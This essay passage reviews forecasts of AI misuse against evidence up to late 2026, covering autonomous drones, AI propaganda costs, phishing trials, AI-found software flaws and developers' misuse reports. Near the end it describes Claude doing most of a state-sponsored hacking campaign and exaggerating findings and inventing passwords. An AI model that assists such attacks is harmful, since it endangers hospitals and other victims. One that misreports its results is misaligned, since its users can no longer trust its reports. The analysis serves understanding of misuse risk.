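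Several readers asked why defenders could not use drones too. Choussat replied that an attacker can send everything to one place, while the defender has to cover every place. Douhet made the same argument about bombers, and radar proved him wrong. Small drones flying low among buildings are much harder to track than bombers over the Channel, so defense may be harder this time, but Choussat's argument still depends on detection not improving.

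### The assumptions in December 2026

| Assumption | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Armed drones are cheap and lethal | True at about $400 each; nowhere near $10 |
| Governments make them by the million | True of piloted drones; no government is known to mass-produce autonomous microdrones for killing civilians |
| Drones can choose and strike targets without an operator | True of some Russian designs; most small drones still have pilots |
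| No effective defence exists | False for today's drones; less certain for autonomous ones |
| Armed groups can get military drones | True, often with a state's help |
| Small groups can launch autonomous mass attacks on civilians | No known case |

Prices have not fallen as much as the forecasts implied. Ukraine's output of FPV drones rose at least 600-fold between 2022 and 2025, which by Turchin's rule should have cut the price to about a sixth. An FPV drone still costs about $400, roughly what charities were paying in 2023. This isn't quite a fair test of the rule, because the motors and cameras came from factories that were already making them in bulk, and armies keep adding better radios and cameras. But it suggests that the easy savings had already been made before the war began.

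Autonomy has moved faster, mainly because jamming breaks the link to the pilot and so makes a drone that can carry on alone more useful. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, a technology it began developing in 2023. Some Russian drones and cruise missiles can navigate without satellites, and some designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but Kryzhanivska doesn't say whether the drones that hit Kyiv chose their own targets. Analysts also suspect that Russia has been flying jet drones by day, when they are easier to shoot down, to train such systems for later attacks.

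In 2017 Russell guessed that a wartime crash programme could mass-produce miniature autonomous weapons in under two years, and he gave about the same figure in 2021. No government is known to have tried, so the guess remains untested. The nearest comparison is Russia, which three years after it began developing autonomous guidance had some large drones able to choose targets but no known swarm of tiny ones. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, Amy McAuliffe (2026) expects battlefield incentives to strengthen and worries that they will remove humans from targeting altogether.

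The film was wrong about defences, at least for the drones that exist. Russell told Crowder in 2017 that he knew of no effective countermeasures. Since then jammers, nets, guns and interceptors have stopped most FPV drones on many parts of the front and nearly all of Russia's piston-engined drones. Much of that protection came from jamming, which may lose its effect against AI guidance. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026; roughly "The development can no longer be stopped") discusses why, and what dummy targets could do instead. The gain to an attacker might be limited, because on the figures from Jajcay's FPV team, drones immune to jamming would need only about a third fewer launches per hit.

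Ukraine's defences also took years to build, and they are densest around its front line and its biggest cities. A city at peace has almost none of them, so a surprise attack there would face far weaker defences than Ukraine's record suggests. Weaver pointed out that police cannot fire lasers or bullets over a crowd, and that a million-dollar defence is outrageously expensive for a town. The first attack of this kind would probably do the most damage, because governments would spend heavily on defence afterwards.

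### Armed groups with drones

Armed groups were slow to adopt drones. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Kallenborn said the earliest terrorist interest he could find was Aum Shinrikyo's in the 1990s, about thirty years after radio-controlled aircraft became available. The first heavy user was Islamic State, which flew about 300 drones around Mosul in one month. Kallenborn explains the delay by arguing that groups change their methods when security measures block the old ones. Barriers against car bombs had become common after 2001, and drones can fly over them.

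Attacks have since become more frequent and in some cases much deadlier. In January 2018 rebels in Syria sent homemade drones against a Russian air base. Scharre counts 13 drones, while Turchin counts 31 and says they cost about $200 each and did millions of dollars of damage. According to War on the Rocks, the drones flew to preset coordinates, so they were autonomous only in the way a Shahed is. That August somebody tried and failed to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with two explosive drones. In October 2023 drones hit a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, and killed at least 89 people, including relatives of the cadets. No group claimed the attack. In September 2025 a drone strike blamed on the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group, killed more than 70 people at a mosque in El Fasher.

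These are mass killings by ordinary standards, and drones made them easier. But nobody has shown that the drones chose their own victims in any of them, and each attack killed tens of people, far fewer than the half a city imagined in the film. The Rapid Support Forces also control territory and have foreign suppliers, so they are more like the small states in the 2020 forum reply than a terrorist cell.

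Scharre's 2018 forecast has done well so far. Attacks by armed groups have grown in number and scale, and the Houthis have launched hundreds of drones. More of those drones now fly preset routes, though no armed group is publicly known to have used a cooperating swarm. None of the attacks has approached the scale of a weapon of mass destruction, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Nine years without an attack like the one in the film would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate as high as one every three years. For most of those nine years nobody was making the weapon, so we can infer little from the lack of attacks about what would happen if a state did.

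Choussat's forecast will take longer to check, because it cannot be proved wrong before 2041. Choussat predicts that cheap swarms of thousands or even millions of killer drones will eventually be available to everyone, and writes that it matters little whether this takes "5, 10, or 15 years". Russell made a firmer prediction in 2017, when he put the odds of a ban within ten years below 50%. One year before that deadline, Choussat reports that the United Nations has done little more than condemn autonomous weapons in principle and has not yet agreed on what counts as one.

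## AI-assisted hacking, fraud and propaganda

Forecasts about AI-assisted hacking, fraud and propaganda are easier to check than other forecasts of AI misuse, because criminals and propagandists have had capable language models since late 2022 and have used them often enough to leave records. No armed group is known to have launched a swarm of autonomous drones or made a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. Many of the forecasts about hacking, fraud and propaganda began with the price of a single unit, as the case for the torpedo boat did.

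### The cost formula for misuse

A fraudster doesn't have to destroy anything, only to come out ahead. A stolen password earns nothing until someone uses it to take money and moves that money out of the bank's reach. A propagandist gains nothing from a post that changes no minds. The formula for weapons therefore needs an extra term:

cost per gain = (price per attempt / chance of success) + cost of turning one success into gain

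The total harm also depends on how many people want to try and how many attempts each makes. The figures below are invented and describe a fraud that starts with a personalised email.

| Illustrative case | Price per email | Chance of success | Cost of turning a success into gain | Cost per gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes each email | $5 | 1% | $200 | $700 |
| A model writes each email | $0.01 | 1% | $200 | $201 |
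| The model's price falls by 90 percent | $0.001 | 1% | $200 | about $200 |
| Spam filters stop nine emails in ten | $0.01 | 0.1% | $200 | $210 |
| Banks make stolen money twice as hard to move | $0.01 | 1% | $400 | $401 |

Replacing a person with a model cuts the fraudster's cost by more than two-thirds, but later price cuts save almost nothing. In the weapons example, jamming that stopped three-quarters of the drones quadrupled the cost per target, whereas a filter that stops nine in ten emails adds only nine dollars per victim. The filter still protects people unless the fraudster responds by sending ten times as many emails. Making the money harder to move raises the fraudster's costs far more than filtering does.

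### Musser's model of propaganda

The most careful of the early cost estimates is Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*. Musser, then at Georgetown University, asked when a propaganda office would save money by having a model draft social media posts and a person approve them. That is cheaper than writing by hand when:

(wage / drafts reviewed per hour + model's fee per draft) / share of drafts usable < wage / posts written per hour

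Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations, and calculated an average labor cost of 44 cents a post. The model's fee was at most 2.4 cents. Nobody had measured how much faster a propagandist could review a post than write one, so Musser used a range of two to ten times from studies of programmers using AI.

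At the middle of those ranges, a person earning $5.47 an hour can write 15 posts an hour, at 36 cents each, or review 90 model-written drafts, at about 6 cents each plus a cent for the model. If 75 percent of the drafts are usable, each finished post costs a little over 9 cents. Musser ran 10,000 combinations of the inputs and found that a model pays for itself, on average, once about 25 percent of its drafts are usable. At 75 percent, it would save about $3 million over a campaign of ten million posts, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

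Musser also examined whether AI companies could deter propagandists by monitoring for misuse and closing accounts. If only one model were available, a company would have to catch about 4 percent of outputs to push propagandists back to writing by hand. But if a free, downloadable model were 90 percent as good, monitoring could add less than $250,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign, because propagandists would switch to it.

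The model covers only writing, and Musser warned that running a large network of fake accounts often costs more than filling it with posts. If writing makes up a fifth of a campaign's budget, a 70 percent saving on writing cuts the whole budget by 14 percent. Musser also noted that propagandists might ignore a saving because bureaucrats may gain status from the size of their staff and offices often settle for methods that work well enough. Analysts had predicted a wave of Russian deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio) in the 2010s, but for years there were few.

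### The elections of 2024

Public warnings were much less careful. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years and emphasised AI's role in it. Countries with about half the world's population were due to vote that year.

That same month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a fake President Biden told them not to vote in the primary. A political consultant had paid a magician $150 for the recording, which the magician said had cost a dollar to make. Biden won the primary easily without being on the ballot. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million, so the recording was a tiny part of what the attempt cost.

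Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain found 27 pieces of AI-generated content that had spread widely during the 2024 British, French and European Parliament elections, and no sign that any of them had changed a result. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election-related misinformation that its fact-checkers rated. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 political uses of AI from that year's elections. Half were not meant to deceive, and Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

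Propagandists have adopted AI tools. OpenAI said in October 2024 that it had disrupted more than 20 operations that year and that none had built a large, lasting audience. A 2025 study found that a Russian-linked news site published more articles after it started using a language model in 2023, and that American readers found its articles about as persuasive as before.

Musser was about right on the price of writing, and correctly predicted that propagandists would use models to cut it. The people who expected AI to swing elections misjudged how often a post changes a vote. They also assumed that a shortage of posts had been holding propagandists back. Musser estimates that accounts linked to Serbia and those linked to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million inauthentic tweets by the end of 2021, without language models. Studies of influence operations have mostly found small effects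 on opinion, and producing ten times as many posts achieves little if nobody reads them.

This evidence is a weaker guide to 2026, because the studies counted posts, images and recordings, and a model can now argue with one person at a time. In experiments published in 2025, with tens of thousands of British participants, such conversations changed political opinions more than a written message did. However, the participants were paid, and a propagandist would still have to find people willing to talk.

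### Personalised phishing

Fraudsters have long had to choose between sending one crude message to millions of people and researching a few rich victims. Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, argued that language models would remove that choice by making it affordable to send tailored messages to ordinary people as well as to the most valuable targets. Hazell had OpenAI's models write a personalised email to each of more than 600 British members of parliament, for a fraction of a cent per email. With a model from Anthropic, a thousand emails would cost $10 and take under two hours.

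Hazell's cost estimate has held up. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of one personalised email at $0.002 to $0.004. But Hazell did not send the emails, so the estimate did not measure how likely they were to succeed.

Other researchers have since tested AI-written phishing emails on people. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 101 volunteers received either an old scam email, one written by human experts, one written entirely by AI, or one written by AI with human help. IBM had run an earlier test on the staff of a healthcare company, and Reuters later tested AI-written emails on older American volunteers.

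| Trial | Recipients | Clicked on emails written by people | Clicked on emails written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2023 | about 1,600 employees | 14% | 11% |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability*, 2024 | 101 volunteers | 54% (experts); 12% (old scams) | 54%; 56% with human help |
| Reuters, 2025 | 108 older volunteers | – | about 11% |

The 2024 trial supports Hazell's argument best. AI-generated emails drew as many clicks as the experts' emails and four to five times as many as ordinary scam emails. The researchers estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. But each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for a group that measured 54 percent could be anywhere from about 35 to 73 percent. Volunteers in a study are also probably less wary than people at work, and a click is only the first step in a fraud.

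Losses have grown, but more slowly than that. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to internet crime in 2019, $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the FBI. Reported losses grew about 43 percent a year in the three years before chatbots became popular and about 27 percent a year in the three years after. Phishing complaints fell from about 300,000 in 2022 to 193,000 in 2024. In Britain, the banks' trade body counted £629 million stolen through payment fraud in the first half of 2025, up 3 percent on a year earlier.

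These totals can't show whether growth would have slowed further if criminals hadn't had AI. The FBI's 2025 figures include about $890 million in complaints that mentioned AI, roughly 4 percent of the total. In one large case in early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes of colleagues.

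Hazell's estimate was therefore accurate on price and, if anything, too cautious on quality. It left out the cost of everything after the victim clicks. The FBI put direct losses from phishing at only about $70 million in 2024, against $6.6 billion from investment fraud, in which the fraudster usually spends weeks gaining the victim's trust. Criminal gangs in South-East Asia have staffed such schemes with huge numbers of people, many of them trafficked. If a model can hold the conversations that build this trust, it will save fraudsters far more than it does by writing the first email. Losses could then rise quickly, even though cheap emails did little to raise them.

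### What it costs to find a flaw

Cost estimates for AI hacking began in 2024, when *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on websites built for the study with known weaknesses. An attempt cost $4.19 on average and worked 42.7 percent of the time, or $9.81 per hacked website. The paper estimated that a security analyst would cost about $80 for the same work, and warned that neither figure was exact.

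Two months later, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) tested GPT-4 on 15 published flaws in real software. Given the public description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of them, at $8.80 per success. Without the descriptions, it exploited one. The researchers allowed five attempts at each flaw, or 75 in total, so if each attempt cost $3.52 in both cases, that one success cost about $264.

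Later estimates concern previously unknown flaws. In December 2025 Anthropic described a simulated test on 2,849 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency). An OpenAI model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 to a thief, for $3,476 in fees. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that about a thousand runs of its Mythos model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had cost under $20,000 and found several dozen problems, including one that was 27 years old.

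| Test | Price per run | Price per success |
|---|---|---|
| Websites with planted flaws, February 2024 | $4.19 | $9.81 |
| Published flaws with descriptions, April 2024 | $3.52 | $8.80 |
| Same flaws without descriptions | $3.52 (assumed) | about $264 |
| Unknown flaws in smart contracts, December 2025 | $1.22 | $1,738 |
| Unknown flaws in OpenBSD, April 2026 | under $20 | several hundred dollars |

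The price per success rose over two years, even though models improved enormously, because the tests got harder. Comparing the first row with the last would wrongly suggest that hacking had become more expensive, since the GPT-4 of 2024 could not have found the OpenBSD flaws at any price. Anthropic pointed out that the run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. That figure is the unit cost of one run, while the cost per effect also includes the runs that failed.

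Of the cases here, the smart contracts come closest to a complete calculation, because a thief who breaks into one already has the money. The profit was about $109 per flaw, which wouldn't pay for an hour or two of a skilled person's time. It would grow quickly if the fees fell or the model found a contract holding a lot of money, though such contracts also attract more defenders.

### A hundred thousand flaws

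Newly found flaws in widely used software normally get a public number in a catalogue called CVE. VulnCheck, an American security company, counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searches for flaws.

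Forecasters had not expected this. FIRST, an international association of security teams, predicted about 60,000 entries for the year and gave a 10 percent chance of more than 118,000, Computer Weekly reported. FIRST later raised its forecast to about 66,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). From September to mid-November the catalogue grew by about 570 entries a day. At that rate, the year's total will exceed 125,000.

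VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers are known to have used has stayed near 1.4 percent. Because the total number of flaws has doubled, the same share now means about twice as many used flaws. It would be about 670 flaws on 2025's total and is already about 1,400 on 2026's.

The share of published flaws that attackers exploit depends on how people count. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited ones in 2025, equal to 1.8 percent of the number published that year, but many of the 884 dated from earlier years. CyberScoop reported that 422 flaws, or about 1 percent, were both published and exploited in 2025. The number of published flaws has grown partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, so Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, does not calculate a share. Attackers have also had less time to exploit recent flaws, so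 the share for 2026 will probably rise.

Absolute numbers are a better guide.

| | 2025, whole year | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| New flaws recorded | 48,150 | 100,222 (13 November) |
| Flaws VulnCheck lists as exploited | 884 | 1,363 (mid-November) |
| Flaws Google counts as disclosed and exploited | 127 | 141 (end of August) |

Google's figures, which use a stricter definition, imply about 18 exploited flaws a month in 2026, up from fewer than 11 (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). So harm, as far as these lists measure it, has risen by more than half.

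Most of VulnCheck's increase came late. Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that nearly 500 flaws were newly exploited in the first half of the year, only slightly above the 2025 rate. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher behind the count, said at the time that early exploitation had not kept pace with the growth in new entries. If the later total uses the same rules, attackers began exploiting more than 850 flaws in the next four and a half months, over twice the earlier rate. That is roughly what one would expect if limited time and skill had held attackers back at first and they later found ways around the limit.

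Google's analysts think AI helps attackers more with exploiting flaws that are already public than with finding new ones. Once a company issues a fix, attackers can work out what it repaired and attack customers who have not installed it. The median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The share of exploited flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29 to 23 percent. More attackers seem to be exploiting flaws that defenders have found than finding their own.

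### Who finds flaws and who fixes them

Defenders have used AI to find flaws on a larger scale than attackers are known to have done. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing to give software makers access to its Mythos model before criminals had anything similar. Of 1,061 published flaws that AI tools had helped to find by the middle of the year, attackers had used 14, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for other flaws. However, Google's analysts found that the flaws found with AI were more likely to let an attacker run programs on the victim's computer (Kovacs 2026, *Google*).

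Finding a software flaw protects users only once someone fixes it. Garrity (2026) tracked 1,611 AI-found flaws against a 90-day deadline and counted 27 fixes by 21 July. By November Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings in open-source software and marked 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

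VulnCheck sells its own information about flaws and writes scornfully about Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's figures and found it partly justified. The public count leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and fix quietly, and these may be the majority. Even so, Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*, used internal documents to describe Microsoft's "mad dash" to fix flaws that Mythos was finding faster than its engineers could repair them.

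Kovacs (2026) reported in *Drupal Flaw Found by Anthropic Scanner Exploited in Attacks* that in late November attackers exploited a critical flaw in Drupal, a system for running websites, that an Anthropic scanner had discovered. The American government gave its agencies three days to install the fix. If nobody had looked for the flaw, attackers might have found it on their own later, or not at all.

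Cheap tools have also produced a lot of junk. In 2025 VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 attack programs for that year's security flaws, up 16.5 percent, and much of the growth was AI-written code, some of which did not work. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) explains that VulnCheck's reviewers most often reject published attack programs because they contain no attack code. Counting every attempt at an attack program would have overstated the danger, much as the number of bombers Mitchell could buy overstated the number of ships they would sink.

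The 2024 hacking estimates were reasonable on price, but anyone who treated GPT-4's single success without a description of the flaw as a lasting limit underestimated the success rate models would reach within two years. People who expected an attack on every new flaw overestimated how many criminals had the time and motive. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, a Microsoft analysis by Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), found that real attacks concentrate on a small group of flaws that are easy to reach and give attackers control of something valuable.

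### What AI developers have seen

AI companies can see what people type into their models, but outside researchers can't. The companies' early reports described modest help to people misusing the models. In January 2025, Google said government-backed hackers were using its Gemini model to work faster but had not gained new abilities from it.

In August 2025 Anthropic described one criminal who used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Another customer with little apparent skill used Claude to build ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sold it for $400 to $1,200 a copy. In November 2025 Anthropic attributed a larger campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic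 estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions.

Claude's errors also limited the campaign's chance of success. It often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes invented passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. The model dated from late 2025, and this obstacle would probably be smaller for a model released a year later.

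These reports show that skilled groups and some unskilled individuals have adopted the tools, but not how common this is. A company reports only the cases it catches and chooses to publish, and it has reasons to appear vigilant. It can't see what people do with downloadable models, which Musser expected large propaganda operations to prefer. The extortion case, with its 17 victims, is still hard to dismiss, because one person did work that had previously taken a team.

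### Misuse that nobody records

All the figures above leave out attacks that nobody noticed. In November 2026 VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a free medical records system that some 100,000 providers use. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws within 23 days. None of the eight was then on the American government's list of exploited flaws, so a hospital that relied on the list would have thought itself safe from these attacks.

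The attacks came from only 12 internet addresses. If each belonged to a different attacker, about a dozen people or groups carried out all the attacks, so the number of attempts can grow even if the number of people who want to try stays small.

Fraud is even harder to count, because many victims never report it and those who do can seldom tell whether a model wrote the message. The FBI's 4 percent is therefore probably too low, though it could be too high for some kinds of fraud if victims blame AI for a convincing lie that a person told. The propaganda studies of 2024 looked for widely spread content that somebody had identified as AI-made. They would have missed ordinary-looking text from a successful operation, but an operation that changed the result of a national vote would probably have left other traces, such as a sudden movement in the polls.

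### Estimates that go out of date

In two years, models went from having a one in fifteen chance of finding an unknown flaw in small open-source programs to finding dozens in a well-defended operating system. Garrity's finding that exploitation had not kept pace with discovery was sound in July but looked doubtful by November. The results of the trial of novices in a biology laboratory could also become outdated quickly.

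Both optimistic and alarming estimates can mislead. A forecaster who took the 50-fold rise in phishing profits at face value in 2024 would have expected far larger losses by now. But someone who concludes from the 2024 elections that AI propaganda doesn't work is relying on evidence from models that are now several generations old. For hacking and fraud, a measured success rate probably stays accurate for about a year, and a price for less.

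### Armies and individuals

Weapons that armies bought may be a poor guide to tools that anyone can rent. Horowitz's two obstacles to adoption, money and reorganisation, are both low for a lone fraudster, who needs a subscription and no new doctrine. Unlike Ukraine's drone units, the extortionist Anthropic described needed neither a procurement office nor a training school. On that reasoning, misuse by individuals should spread faster than any of the military cases suggest.

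Most of the damage, however, comes from organisations. Ransomware gangs divide the work among specialists, the South-East Asian fraud compounds employ thousands of people, and state propaganda offices have budgets and managers. These groups would have to change their habits to adopt AI, and Musser's reasons for doubting that they would bother resemble fighter pilots' reasons for resisting guided bombs. Horowitz's theory fits them fairly well.

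Defence differs more, because an army has to build a jammer for every stretch of front, while a software company can write one fix and copy it to every customer for free. This should give software defenders an advantage that armies in trenches never had, provided that people install the fix. Many don't, or can't without interrupting work at a hospital or factory. Fraud victims have even less protection, because no commander trains them or changes their tactics after the first loss.

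Attackers also lose less when an attempt fails. A torpedo boat that missed was often lost with its crew, whereas a failed phishing email costs a third of a cent and rarely leads to the sender's arrest. Misusers can therefore keep making attempts that almost always fail, as long as the rare success pays for them. Criminals also don't bear the harm they cause to others. When a gang shuts down a hospital for a ransom of $500,000, the harm to patients can be many times larger than the gain. A cost-exchange ratio leaves out that harm because the attacker didn't set out to cause it.
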